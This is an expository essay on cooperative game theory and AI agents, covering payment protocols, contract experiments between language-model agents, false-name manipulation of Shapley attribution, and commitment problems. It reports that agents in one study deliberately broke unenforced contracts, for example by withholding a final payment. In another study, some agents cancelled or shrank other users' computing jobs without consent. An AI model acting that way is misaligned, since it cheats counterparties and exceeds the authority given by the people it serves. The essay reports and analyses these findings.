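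The same model may behave differently when it acts for somebody else. Meta's Llama 4 Scout offered about 46 per cent of the money when prompted as the player dividing it, and about 1 per cent when advising that player. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found that translating 18 dilemmas into English moved eight models' choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) favours describing a model by several rankings instead of one.

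There is fairly good evidence that capable models rank outcomes coherently within a given test, but much weaker evidence that they attach a stable value to a unit of anything. Transferable utility requires such a stable value. Until a model's own preferences show one, the principal's money is a better basis for calculating a coalition's worth.

### What a payment system adds

Agents can already move their principals' money. Personal agents such as Muse and Dots buy things through accounts their users have connected. x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets an agent pay for a web service without opening an account. When the agent requests data, the server replies with a price and the web's standard code for "payment required". The agent then signs a payment, typically in a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar, and repeats the request.

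Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from 2025, deals mainly with an agent's authority to pay. The principal signs a digital mandate that states what the agent may buy and on what terms, such as a maximum price. The seller and the payment company can check the mandate before accepting the agent's order.

Such systems make side payments possible, but transferable utility also requires the receiver to gain as much as the payer loses. Fees alone can make the gain smaller than the loss. If a payment costs 30 cents plus 3 per cent, a payment of 100 dollars delivers 96.70, while a payment of 1 dollar delivers only 67 cents. Principals come closest to risk neutrality in small, frequent deals, but fixed fees take the largest share of these, so a low-fee way to make tiny payments would bring such deals closer to transferable utility.

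A payment system does not change the agents' objectives, even if it is free and instant. B could send A's principal 1,000 dollars, and A would still refuse the faster plan if its instructions put accuracy first. A's mandate can also cap what A may pay, even if the system could transfer more.

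## What happens when AI agents are given enforceable agreements in experiments?

Most researchers who test agreements between AI agents avoid the question of whose utility to count by giving the agents points and telling each one to collect as many as it can. This design makes utility transferable. In most of these experiments, the researchers' software also enforces the agreements, without mistakes and at no cost to the agents. The results therefore show how well agents use binding agreements, but not how easily agents in a real market could get them.

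### Agents that learn by trial and error

In *Get It in Writing* (2023; journal version 2024), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let one agent propose a contract before a game begins. The contract lists payments between the agents for every situation and every combination of actions, and may include a payment on signing. It takes effect only if all the agents accept it. They can then act as they like, but the software makes the payments, so no agent can break the contract.

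In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. Suppose A proposes a contract under which any player who defects pays the other 1.5. A lone defector then keeps 1.5 of its 3, and the other player gets 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so both cooperate and get 2. A can do better by asking B for a signing fee of 1. B is left with 1, which is what it would get without a contract, and A gets 3.

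Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can write any contract of this kind, with large enough payments, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total payoff. The proposer has to leave the others what they would get without a contract but keeps the rest, so it earns most by making the total as large as possible. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, by contrast, promises took effect without anyone else's consent, and two players often reached an inefficient outcome.

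The theorem assumes that the contract can depend on the full state of the game and on every agent's actions, or at least on enough to identify who deviated. It also assumes a single proposer. If two agents can make proposals, one may use its contract to raise what it would get by rejecting the other's, and the agents' total payoff can fall short of the maximum. Agents also vote at the same time, so each may reject a good contract because it expects another to reject it. Ruling this out requires assuming that each agent votes as if its own vote decided the outcome.

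Christoffersen and colleagues then trained groups of two, four and eight agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. In a game called Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river, which earns no points. Contracts let agents commit to giving each other points for cleaning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts led to full cooperation in groups of all three sizes. Agents that could give each other points, but could not commit to doing so, did far worse.

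Another game shows why the agents need payments as well as commitment. An ambulance is stuck behind several cars and loses 100 points for every moment of delay, while each car loses only 1. No car would sign a contract that simply bound it to give way, so the ambulance has to pay the cars to do so.

The agents found good contracts less easily than one might expect from the theorem. Christoffersen and colleagues designed the contracts themselves, and the agents chose only one number, such as the payment for each piece of rubbish. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, ordinary training still fell short, because the agents were learning which contract to propose while also learning how to act under it. They did much better when they first practised under randomly chosen contracts.

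Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) use a simpler contract, in which agents commit to sharing a fixed proportion of whatever they earn, so there is no need to identify who did what. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if each player gives the other a third of its payoff, a lone defector keeps 2 of its 3 points, no more than it would get by cooperating. But in some games with many players, the agents would have to share almost everything they earn to remove the incentive to defect.

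### Contracts between language models

Language models can propose and discuss contracts without special training for each game. *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 agents. Again the researchers fixed the form of the contract and the agents chose the size of the penalty. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts raised each agent's average reward from 10 to 30. In Harvest, a game where picking apples too quickly stops new ones from growing, contracts raised the group's total by 33 per cent. When the agents could also choose whom to contract with and for how long, they did worse.

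In one version of Harvest, only half the agents could sign contracts. They earned more than the others, who responded by picking apples more aggressively, and total earnings rose by only 15 per cent. The contracts therefore changed how outsiders behaved, an effect that a characteristic function would leave out. Yan and colleagues ran each version of Harvest only five times, and they chose the members of the contracting group themselves rather than letting the agents decide.

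*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with three other ways of supporting cooperation. It tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a two-player game in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price, and a game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return.

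Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see a new partner's record. A mediator acted for the players who delegated to it, and contracts moved points between players depending on their actions. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

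| | Average over all six models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation | 0.23 to 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Theory gives little reason to expect these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can sustain full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For reputation, the proof assumes that players can also see the records of a partner's earlier partners. But universal defection is also an equilibrium under every mechanism. The models' scores depended on whether they could find a cooperative arrangement and trust the others to follow it. Showing them the earlier partners' records lowered their score under reputation from 0.32 to 0.23. Mediators' lead over repetition could be due to chance, since the repetition score has a margin of error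 of about 0.14.

The agents had to write the contracts and the mediators' rules themselves. Each player made a proposal and marked the proposals it approved of, and the proposal with the most approvals won. Each player then decided whether to accept the winning contract or delegate to the winning mediator. The group needed only one good proposal, which helped the weaker models. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In the investment game, most models' contracts did this only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

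The 2024 model GPT-4o and a small Qwen model did worst. They often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was clearly best. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the better action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Contracts were easier for these models, because once a good contract was in force the best action was easy to see.

For the last column of the table, Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if principals kept switching to the models that scored best. Without a mechanism, the models that sometimes cooperated would disappear and welfare would fall. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that cooperated reliably would take over. A model that does well by exploiting weak partners loses its advantage as those partners disappear, which is what happened to the small Qwen model in the public goods game. The calculation assumes that principals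 can see how well other models do and that nobody builds a new model to exploit the cooperators.

An average of 0.80 also does not show who gets the gains. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56, partly because it was sometimes too generous to agents that defected.

### Promises, code and plain language

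In CoopEval, the agents chose from a short list of actions. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested agreements that players carry out over many moves. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each must give up a chip of the same colour to enter a square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they may need each other's help. A player gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise. Each of six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, played against a copy of itself on 80 boards.

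Without contracts, a player could promise to pay for some of the other's later moves, but nothing enforced the promise. On average, players failed to keep these promises 32 per cent of the time, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In the coded version, another model turned the agreed terms into a list of squares and payments, which both players had to approve. The software transferred the chips automatically, and a player that couldn't supply a promised chip lost its whole score. These contracts raised the players' joint reward from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

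In the plain-language version, another model read the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, this version produced worse results than having no contract.

| | Both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Coded contract | 79% |
| No contract | 61% |
| Plain-language contract | 46% |

Plain-language and coded contracts both covered about 1.3 squares per player on average, so players usually still had to trade for the rest. They proposed about 3.0 further deals per game with coded contracts but only 1.4 with plain-language ones. Players that turned down a trade under a plain-language contract cited the contract as their reason 94 per cent of the time, even though it was often insufficient. They seem to have relied on it as if it were complete.

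On another set of boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not. The stronger player could earn 70 points alone and the weaker player 0, while together they could earn 140. A balanced exchange of chips gives them 70 each, which is the least the stronger player should accept. The Shapley value would give the stronger player 105 and the weaker one 35. Coded trading contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. In about half the contracts on these boards, the two players promised to provide chips for equal numbers of squares.

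The agents bargained and shared their gains differently when contracts moved points instead of chips, even though their fallbacks were the same in both cases. Only one player was promised anything on 39 per cent of the boards with points contracts. For the Qwen models, it was 74 per cent. Stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it demands secured 7.4 points more than they gave, on average. A player could promise at most 20 points, so the points contract alone could not have produced the Shapley division.

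### Contracts that nobody enforces

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests contracts that nobody enforces. In its test, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract and then carry it out over eleven weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. The customer can stop paying, or the caterer can stop delivering, at any time. The study used three recent models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

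The agents reached an agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When prices and supplies were certain, their contracts were close to efficient. But when ingredient prices fluctuated, deliveries went missing and stock spoiled, many contracts left one side worse off than no deal. In one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The agents could include clauses on what to do after a shortfall, but they did so only when told to, and the clauses helped little. A simple program that gradually lowered its demands reached better contracts than the agents did.

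Sajja and colleagues tested compliance separately, using 180 prepared contracts and a programmed partner that kept its side as long as the agent did. The agents broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. The 90 per cent figure was for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment once the caterer had delivered everything. It ended with an average of 366 dollars in money and goods, compared with 344 for a program that kept the contract. The caterer had no later delivery to withhold in response, which is the last-round problem of repeated games.

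Making the contracts easier to keep did not reduce breaches. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 94 per cent of the customers' breaches and 56 per cent of the suppliers' breaches as deliberate. The agents quickly stopped cooperating with a partner that cheated them, although Claude Opus 5 lost about 20 dollars as a supplier before it stopped.

Breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent when the researchers told the agents not to break a contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again. The agents also earned less, and as suppliers they earned much less than the program that kept its contracts. So a principal can make its agent fairly reliable with a sentence of instructions, but it has a financial reason not to. Its partners usually can't see the instructions, so they would do better to insist that the last payment go into escrow before the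 last delivery.

### Reopening the terms

An enforcer may also have to stop the parties from changing a contract they both signed. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a case in which a seller can adapt a machine for one buyer. Adapting it costs $8,000 and raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The machine is worth nothing to anyone else. Once the seller has spent the $8,000, the buyer can offer $1,000, and the seller will accept because that is better than nothing. A seller that expects this won't adapt the machine, and the two lose a net gain of $4,000.

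An option to buy at 15 solves the problem. The buyer will use the option only if the machine is worth more than 15, so the seller adapts the machine and earns 7. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, the buyer will again offer 1. Yao and colleagues compared agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with people in an earlier laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the seller adapted the product.

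| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5 | 0 |
| Fixed price | 23.4 | 0 |
| Option, no new offers | 90.9 | 100 |
| Option, new offers allowed | 67.2 | 0 |

Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change the agents' investment. When Yao and colleagues lowered the option price so that the buyer would use the option anyway, no seller paid to adapt the machine, so the agents weren't simply repeating a textbook answer. But the agents played only once with each partner, and GPT-6.1 Sol took part in every game.

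Renegotiation helped the players in Ray's example, but here it destroys the gain. The seller can veto any new price, but by the time the buyer makes its offer, the seller does best by accepting. A sense of what the original contract entitled them to may have protected some of the human sellers. Agents like these would need a contract that rules out later deals, and an enforcer that refuses to carry out a new deal even when both parties ask for it.

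### Larger groups

Most of the games language models played in these experiments had only two players. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) placed larger groups in three financial situations. Fifteen depositors can withdraw from a bank, which fails if too many do. Eight lenders can demand early repayment from a borrower whose assets pay out later. Fifteen backers can fund a project that needs 14 of them. In each case the agents do best if enough of them commit their money, but an agent that commits while others hold back may end up worse off.

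The experiments compared three kinds of commitment. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder could offer to pay agents that promised to stay. In the second, it could ask for the same promise without payment. In the third, the agents could form a coalition themselves. A paid promise was final, but agents could leave the other two arrangements after giving notice. The software enforced the promises while they were in effect. Seven models each played every version five times, with these success rates.

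| | Bank survives | Borrower repays | Project launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23% | 17% | 77% |
| Paid promises | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| Unpaid promises | 71% | 63% | 86% |
| Self-organised coalition | 74% | 57% | 86% |

Payment made a promise firmer but more expensive. The bank owed the money it had promised, which brought it closer to insolvency, so it made few offers. Promises without payment attracted more agents early on, which seems to have reassured the others. The group succeeded 82 per cent of the time when more than 45 per cent of the money was committed within three rounds, compared with 37 per cent when no more than a tenth was committed.

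The results behind these averages differed sharply between models. With self-organised coalitions, five of the seven models saved the bank in every run, while the other two, both GPT models, saved it in one run in ten. All the agents in a run used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how a mixed group would do. The comparison also overstates the effect of commitment alone, because coalition members could see how much the others had committed and show the total to outsiders, while agents without an agreement could not communicate at all.

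Fu and colleagues let agents form and leave a coalition, but members did not bargain over how to share a joint gain, and those who left could not start a rival project. The core is about the possibility that members leave to start one. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) studies this possibility in theory and recommends that software agents use escrow or forfeitable deposits to make leaving costly. It finds that n players who share their long-term gains, instead of each period's gains, all join one coalition within n − 1 moves. It also warns that such a coalition may be a cartel.

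An experiment could test the core directly by letting A, B and C negotiate over their joint earnings while any two of them can leave and sign their own enforceable contract. If they had 90 dollars to divide, an equal split of 30 each would be in the core, so the result might be hard to interpret. With 80 dollars, the core predicts that C gets no more than 20, while agents that simply favour equality would give C nearly 27.

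## Will societies of AI agents fit the theory better than human societies do?

In most of these experiments, software enforced agreements perfectly. People do business without perfect enforcement, so AI agents could have much less reliable enforcement and still fit cooperative game theory better than people do.

### How binding are human agreements?

Contracts between people are usually incomplete, meaning that they leave out things that later turn out to matter. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart (2017) gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term contract for coal, but they cannot list every possible impurity, and ten years later ash becomes a problem. The mine may be within its rights to deliver coal with a high ash content, and it can charge a lot to switch because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive for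 the plant. Enforcing the contract exactly as written would not help the plant.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The costs and benefits of ownership*, argued that ownership fills such gaps, because an owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. If the plant buys the mine, it can order cleaner coal. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, built a cooperative game on this idea, in which a coalition's worth depends on the assets its members control.

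In one of Hart and Moore's examples, a chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine. The chef's new skill would be worth 240 to a tycoon, but only aboard a particular yacht, and nobody can write a contract in advance. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need both the skipper and the tycoon. Each of the three would get 80, which is less than the training costs, so the chef doesn't train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and the chef and the tycoon get 120 each, so the chef trains. Hart and Moore use the Shapley value for the later bargaining, when everyone can see what there is to divide, and Nash equilibrium for the earlier investments that no contract covers.

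Businesses often ignore even the contracts they have. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly connected with manufacturers in Wisconsin. One packaging company had audited its orders and found that in 60 to 75 per cent of them, depending on the year, the parties had not agreed on terms or had not formed a contract. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancellations expected to pay only the seller's main expenses, although the law also entitled the seller to its lost profit. When something went wrong, they telephoned the other party. One said that "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you want to keep doing business.

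They could do this because they had other protection. Sellers wanted repeat orders, buyers gossiped about bad suppliers, most products were easy to test, and nearly everyone thought that a firm should keep its word. Macaulay called the findings preliminary and warned that the sample might be biased. Still, the findings suggest that courts were mainly a last resort, and that repeated play was much of the reason firms kept these agreements.

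AI agents could easily close some of the gaps. Buyers and sellers in Macaulay's study often exchanged forms with contradictory terms, because a clerk who handled 100 to 500 forms a day had no time to read the small print on the back. An agent could read it on every form. But the agent would not have foreseen the ash, and it has no long relationship with the other side to fall back on.

### Cheaper bargaining

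*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, made the optimistic case in 2025. It starts from Coase's 1937 argument that the costs of using markets shape how people organise firms. Agents may soon find partners, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very little cost. An agent can bargain with many landlords at once, and start work in January 2026 on a rental for summer 2027.

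Agents could also make it easier to get information that people are reluctant to ask for. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of what the employer will infer. If every applicant's agent is committed to asking every lawful question, the employer can't infer anything about a particular applicant from the question.

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* applies the idea to large groups. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming a price for accepting a factory's pollution. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also expects agents to negotiate and verify on people's behalf with little effort.

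The core assumes that any group can get together and object. That has hardly ever been true of thousands of strangers, but it would be closer to true if bargaining were easier. Easier bargaining would not make agreements more stable, though. When A, B and C can earn only 65 dollars together, no division is in the core, but their agreement may last as long as pairs find it too much trouble to organise. Once pairs can form without any trouble, some pair can always do better by leaving.

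Faster bargaining doesn't remove private information either. To stop residents from holding out for absurd sums, Krier suggests that each privately enter the least they would accept, and that everyone receive a common price if the deal goes through. Krier says honesty is then the best policy, but an owner can gain by overstating their price. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, a developer would pay up to $150,000 in total, and all three owners must agree. Honest answers give a common price of $30,000. If the third owner enters $50,000 instead, all three get $50,000. Asking for too much could lose the deal, but that is true in any bargaining. Krier also proposes charging people who repeatedly name very high prices, but this would help only if someone could tell a false price from a sincere one.

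The optimists acknowledge large gaps in their case. Shahidi and colleagues point out that employers can be overwhelmed when job applications take little effort, and that firms may respond to clever shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. They consider the net effect on welfare unknown. Krier concedes that courts must still make people pay what their agents agreed to, that who holds which rights at the start affects who ends up richer, and that a government can break its own promises because no higher authority can enforce them. The optimists therefore have a good argument that AI agents will find and negotiate more agreements, but a weaker one that those agreements will be binding.

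### Strangers to one another

Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, considers how advanced AI systems might convince each other that they will keep their commitments. People share an evolutionary history and are adapted to judging one another's honesty. AI systems trained separately and by different methods might lack this advantage, so they could be worse than people at making credible promises even if they were far more capable in other ways. People cannot predict what someone will do from a snapshot of their brain, and they mostly cannot predict the behavior of even the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons.

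Leskelä finds serious drawbacks in every way around this.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Systems inspect each other's workings | Large networks are hard to read, and a system may have changed something outside itself beforehand |
| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system judges whether the others are sincere | Running it may cost more than the deals are worth |
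| Network of trust | A and C cannot read each other, but both trust B | It depends on which systems happen to understand each other |
| Automatic device | A simple mechanism responds to events without further decisions | It is too rigid for most contracts, and false alarms can set it off |
| Delegation | An agent with different goals bargains for its principal | The other side must be able to verify those goals |
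| Repetition and reputation | A system that breaks a promise loses later deals | A system may be honest only until the stakes are high enough |

The argument dates from about 2020, and agents built on language models have turned out more alike than it assumes. They negotiate in ordinary language, and many run on the same few models, although their instructions may differ. Leskelä also acknowledges that systems might one day redesign themselves to be easier to interpret, in which case they would start out bad at commitment and become good at it later.

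Being good at commitment also has dangers, since it makes threats as well as promises more credible. Leskelä gives one reason to think promises will benefit more, which is that elaborate verification needs both sides to take part, and the target of a threat can refuse. The exceptions are simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats but cannot express a complicated trade. If these devices are the easiest to build, threats may become credible before useful contracts do.

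Commitments can lead two agents into a conflict that neither wants. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who can restrict their own bargaining before it starts. Alice might vow never to accept less than half, or hand the decision to a successor with particular goals. They bargain once each knows the other's final program. If their programs commit them to incompatible demands, each carries out its fallback, which may be to fight.

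Suppose two agents have 100 to divide, and each can either commit early to taking 60 or stay flexible. Two flexible agents get 50 each, a flexible agent facing a committed one gets 40, and two committed agents fight and get nothing. Let c be the chance that the other agent commits. Committing yields 60(1 − c) on average and staying flexible yields 50(1 − c) + 40c, so committing is better if c is below 1/5. If each agent estimates c at 1/10, both commit and fight.

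In a Nash equilibrium with random choices, each agent would commit one time in five, so they would fight only 4 per cent of the time. But the model is designed not to assume that agents have accurate beliefs about each other or reach an equilibrium. The agents could avoid the fight through conditional commitments if they delayed their final choices until they could make such commitments. Alice might also refuse to find out what Bob has committed to, so that Bob gains nothing by committing early, but this fails if Bob has done the same. The model leaves out private information, doubtful commitments and third parties, so it shows how such a conflict could happen but not how likely it is.

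### Who are the players?

A characteristic function needs a fixed list of players, and that list is easy to change when the players are software. In the three-agent example, v(BC) is 30 because B and C lack A's skills. If they can run a copy of A for almost nothing, v(BC) rises to 90, and no core division gives A anything. Retraining can also change what a coalition is worth. The division (40, 30, 20) is in the core, but if a new version of C raised v(BC) to 55 and left the other worths alone, B and C would do better to leave and share 55 than to stay and share 50. If A's principal replaces A with two agents that each do half of its work, the function needs 15 entries instead of 7, although the work is the same.

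That last change can be profitable. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) consider two data owners who can earn something only together, so each has a Shapley value of one half. If one owner divides its data between two accounts, and all three accounts are necessary, each account gets a third and that owner gets two thirds. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can pay every account exactly its Shapley value and also remove all the gains from false names.

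A fee for each extra name can still limit the damage. If two owners have 90 dollars to share, an owner gets 45 with one name, 60 with two and 67.50 with three. A 10-dollar fee would stop the owner at two names, and a fee above 15 dollars would stop it from adding any. Burnat and Davidson also tested a method that treats near-identical data as one contribution. On artificial data, it cut what owners got by submitting duplicates from 1.74 times the honest payment to 0.96 times. But the method can't detect an owner who splits its data into parts that aren't near-identical, so somebody has to check who is behind each account.

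The core has similar weaknesses. Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues point out in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* that several players may also pose as one, or a player may hide some of its skills. They propose a version of the core that withstands these tricks.

Treating the principals as the players would solve much of this, because all of A's copies and accounts would count as one player. It also fits the law. But a principal, like any human party, may be bankrupt or hide abroad. Shahidi and colleagues add that people still dispute whether users or developers should pay when an agent causes harm, so B may not know who would pay for A's mistakes.

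### One owner, one platform, or no authority

When a single owner runs all the agents, they hardly need binding agreements, because the owner decides whatever its instructions left open and can replace an agent that disobeys. False names are pointless, and moving money between the agents changes nothing for the owner. The Shapley value may still help the owner work out which agents are worth what they cost to run, but there is no bargaining for it to describe.

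This setting could become more common. When the power plant buys the mine, the mine's manager has less reason to think of improvements, since the new owner can take part of the gain. Hart and Moore prove that if only one person's investment matters, that person should own all the assets. An AI agent does not need a share of the profits to do its work, so one of the main disadvantages of single ownership would shrink. People who now bargain with outside suppliers might run their own agents instead, leaving fewer independent players to whom cooperative game theory could apply.

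One agent in charge can also work better than several separate agents. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the greatest possible value, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent. In large teams, many agents never acted. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

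These agents couldn't sign contracts or pay one another, so the results show how agents working for different users fare when the theory's assumptions don't hold. In a test with a fully booked clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents met the needs of both the urgent and the displaced patients 70.5 per cent of the time. Stricter booking instructions raised this to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for a single agent without those instructions.

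Agents are most likely to fit the theory better than people do on a well-run platform with many owners. The platform can check who owns each account, define what belongs to whom, hold deposits and make payments, and its users have gains to divide. The arguments of Shahidi and colleagues and Krier apply best here. Incomplete contracts and private information are still problems, and the platform itself becomes a player.

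Suppose A, B and C can earn nothing without the platform. With four players, the platform's Shapley value is the average worth of the agents who arrive before it. Their worth is 0 if the platform arrives first or second, 46 on average if it arrives third, and 90 if it arrives last, so the platform gets 34 of the 90 dollars. A rival platform would reduce this share. But Shahidi and colleagues warn that platforms may shut out other companies' agents and steer users towards their own.

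Leskelä's doubts and the bargaining model matter most when agents have no common authority, such as when rival states run them. Leskelä compares this to international relations, where a standard theory holds that states cannot reliably avoid wars because nobody can enforce their agreements. Repeated dealings, deposits or readable programs might make some promises credible. But a coalition's worth would depend heavily on threats, and the players might disagree about who could threaten what. Without a common authority, agents could easily do worse than people do in ordinary business.

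### When the agreement is a cartel

A binding agreement can also harm people who are not party to it. In the market with three sellers, a cartel raises the price from 3 dollars to 6, cuts sales from 9 units to 6 and raises the sellers' profits from 27 dollars to 36. The buyers' gain, meaning the value they put on their purchases minus what they pay, falls from 40.50 dollars to 18. The cartel is the grand coalition and earns the most that the listed players can, but those players do not include the buyers, who lose 22.50 dollars while the sellers gain 9.

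Three sellers could always meet in a room, so easier bargaining probably matters less to them than a smart contract that enforces an agreement a court would not enforce. Shahidi and colleagues also note that AI pricing agents may cause problems like those in earlier research on pricing algorithms, some of which concerned collusion.

Krier's instant coalitions might help the buyers more than the sellers, because the buyers found it hard to organise. Together they could pay the sellers 10 dollars to keep competing, and both sides would be better off than under the cartel. But each buyer would prefer to leave the payment to the others. If the buyers did pay, other sellers would have a reason to threaten to form a cartel.
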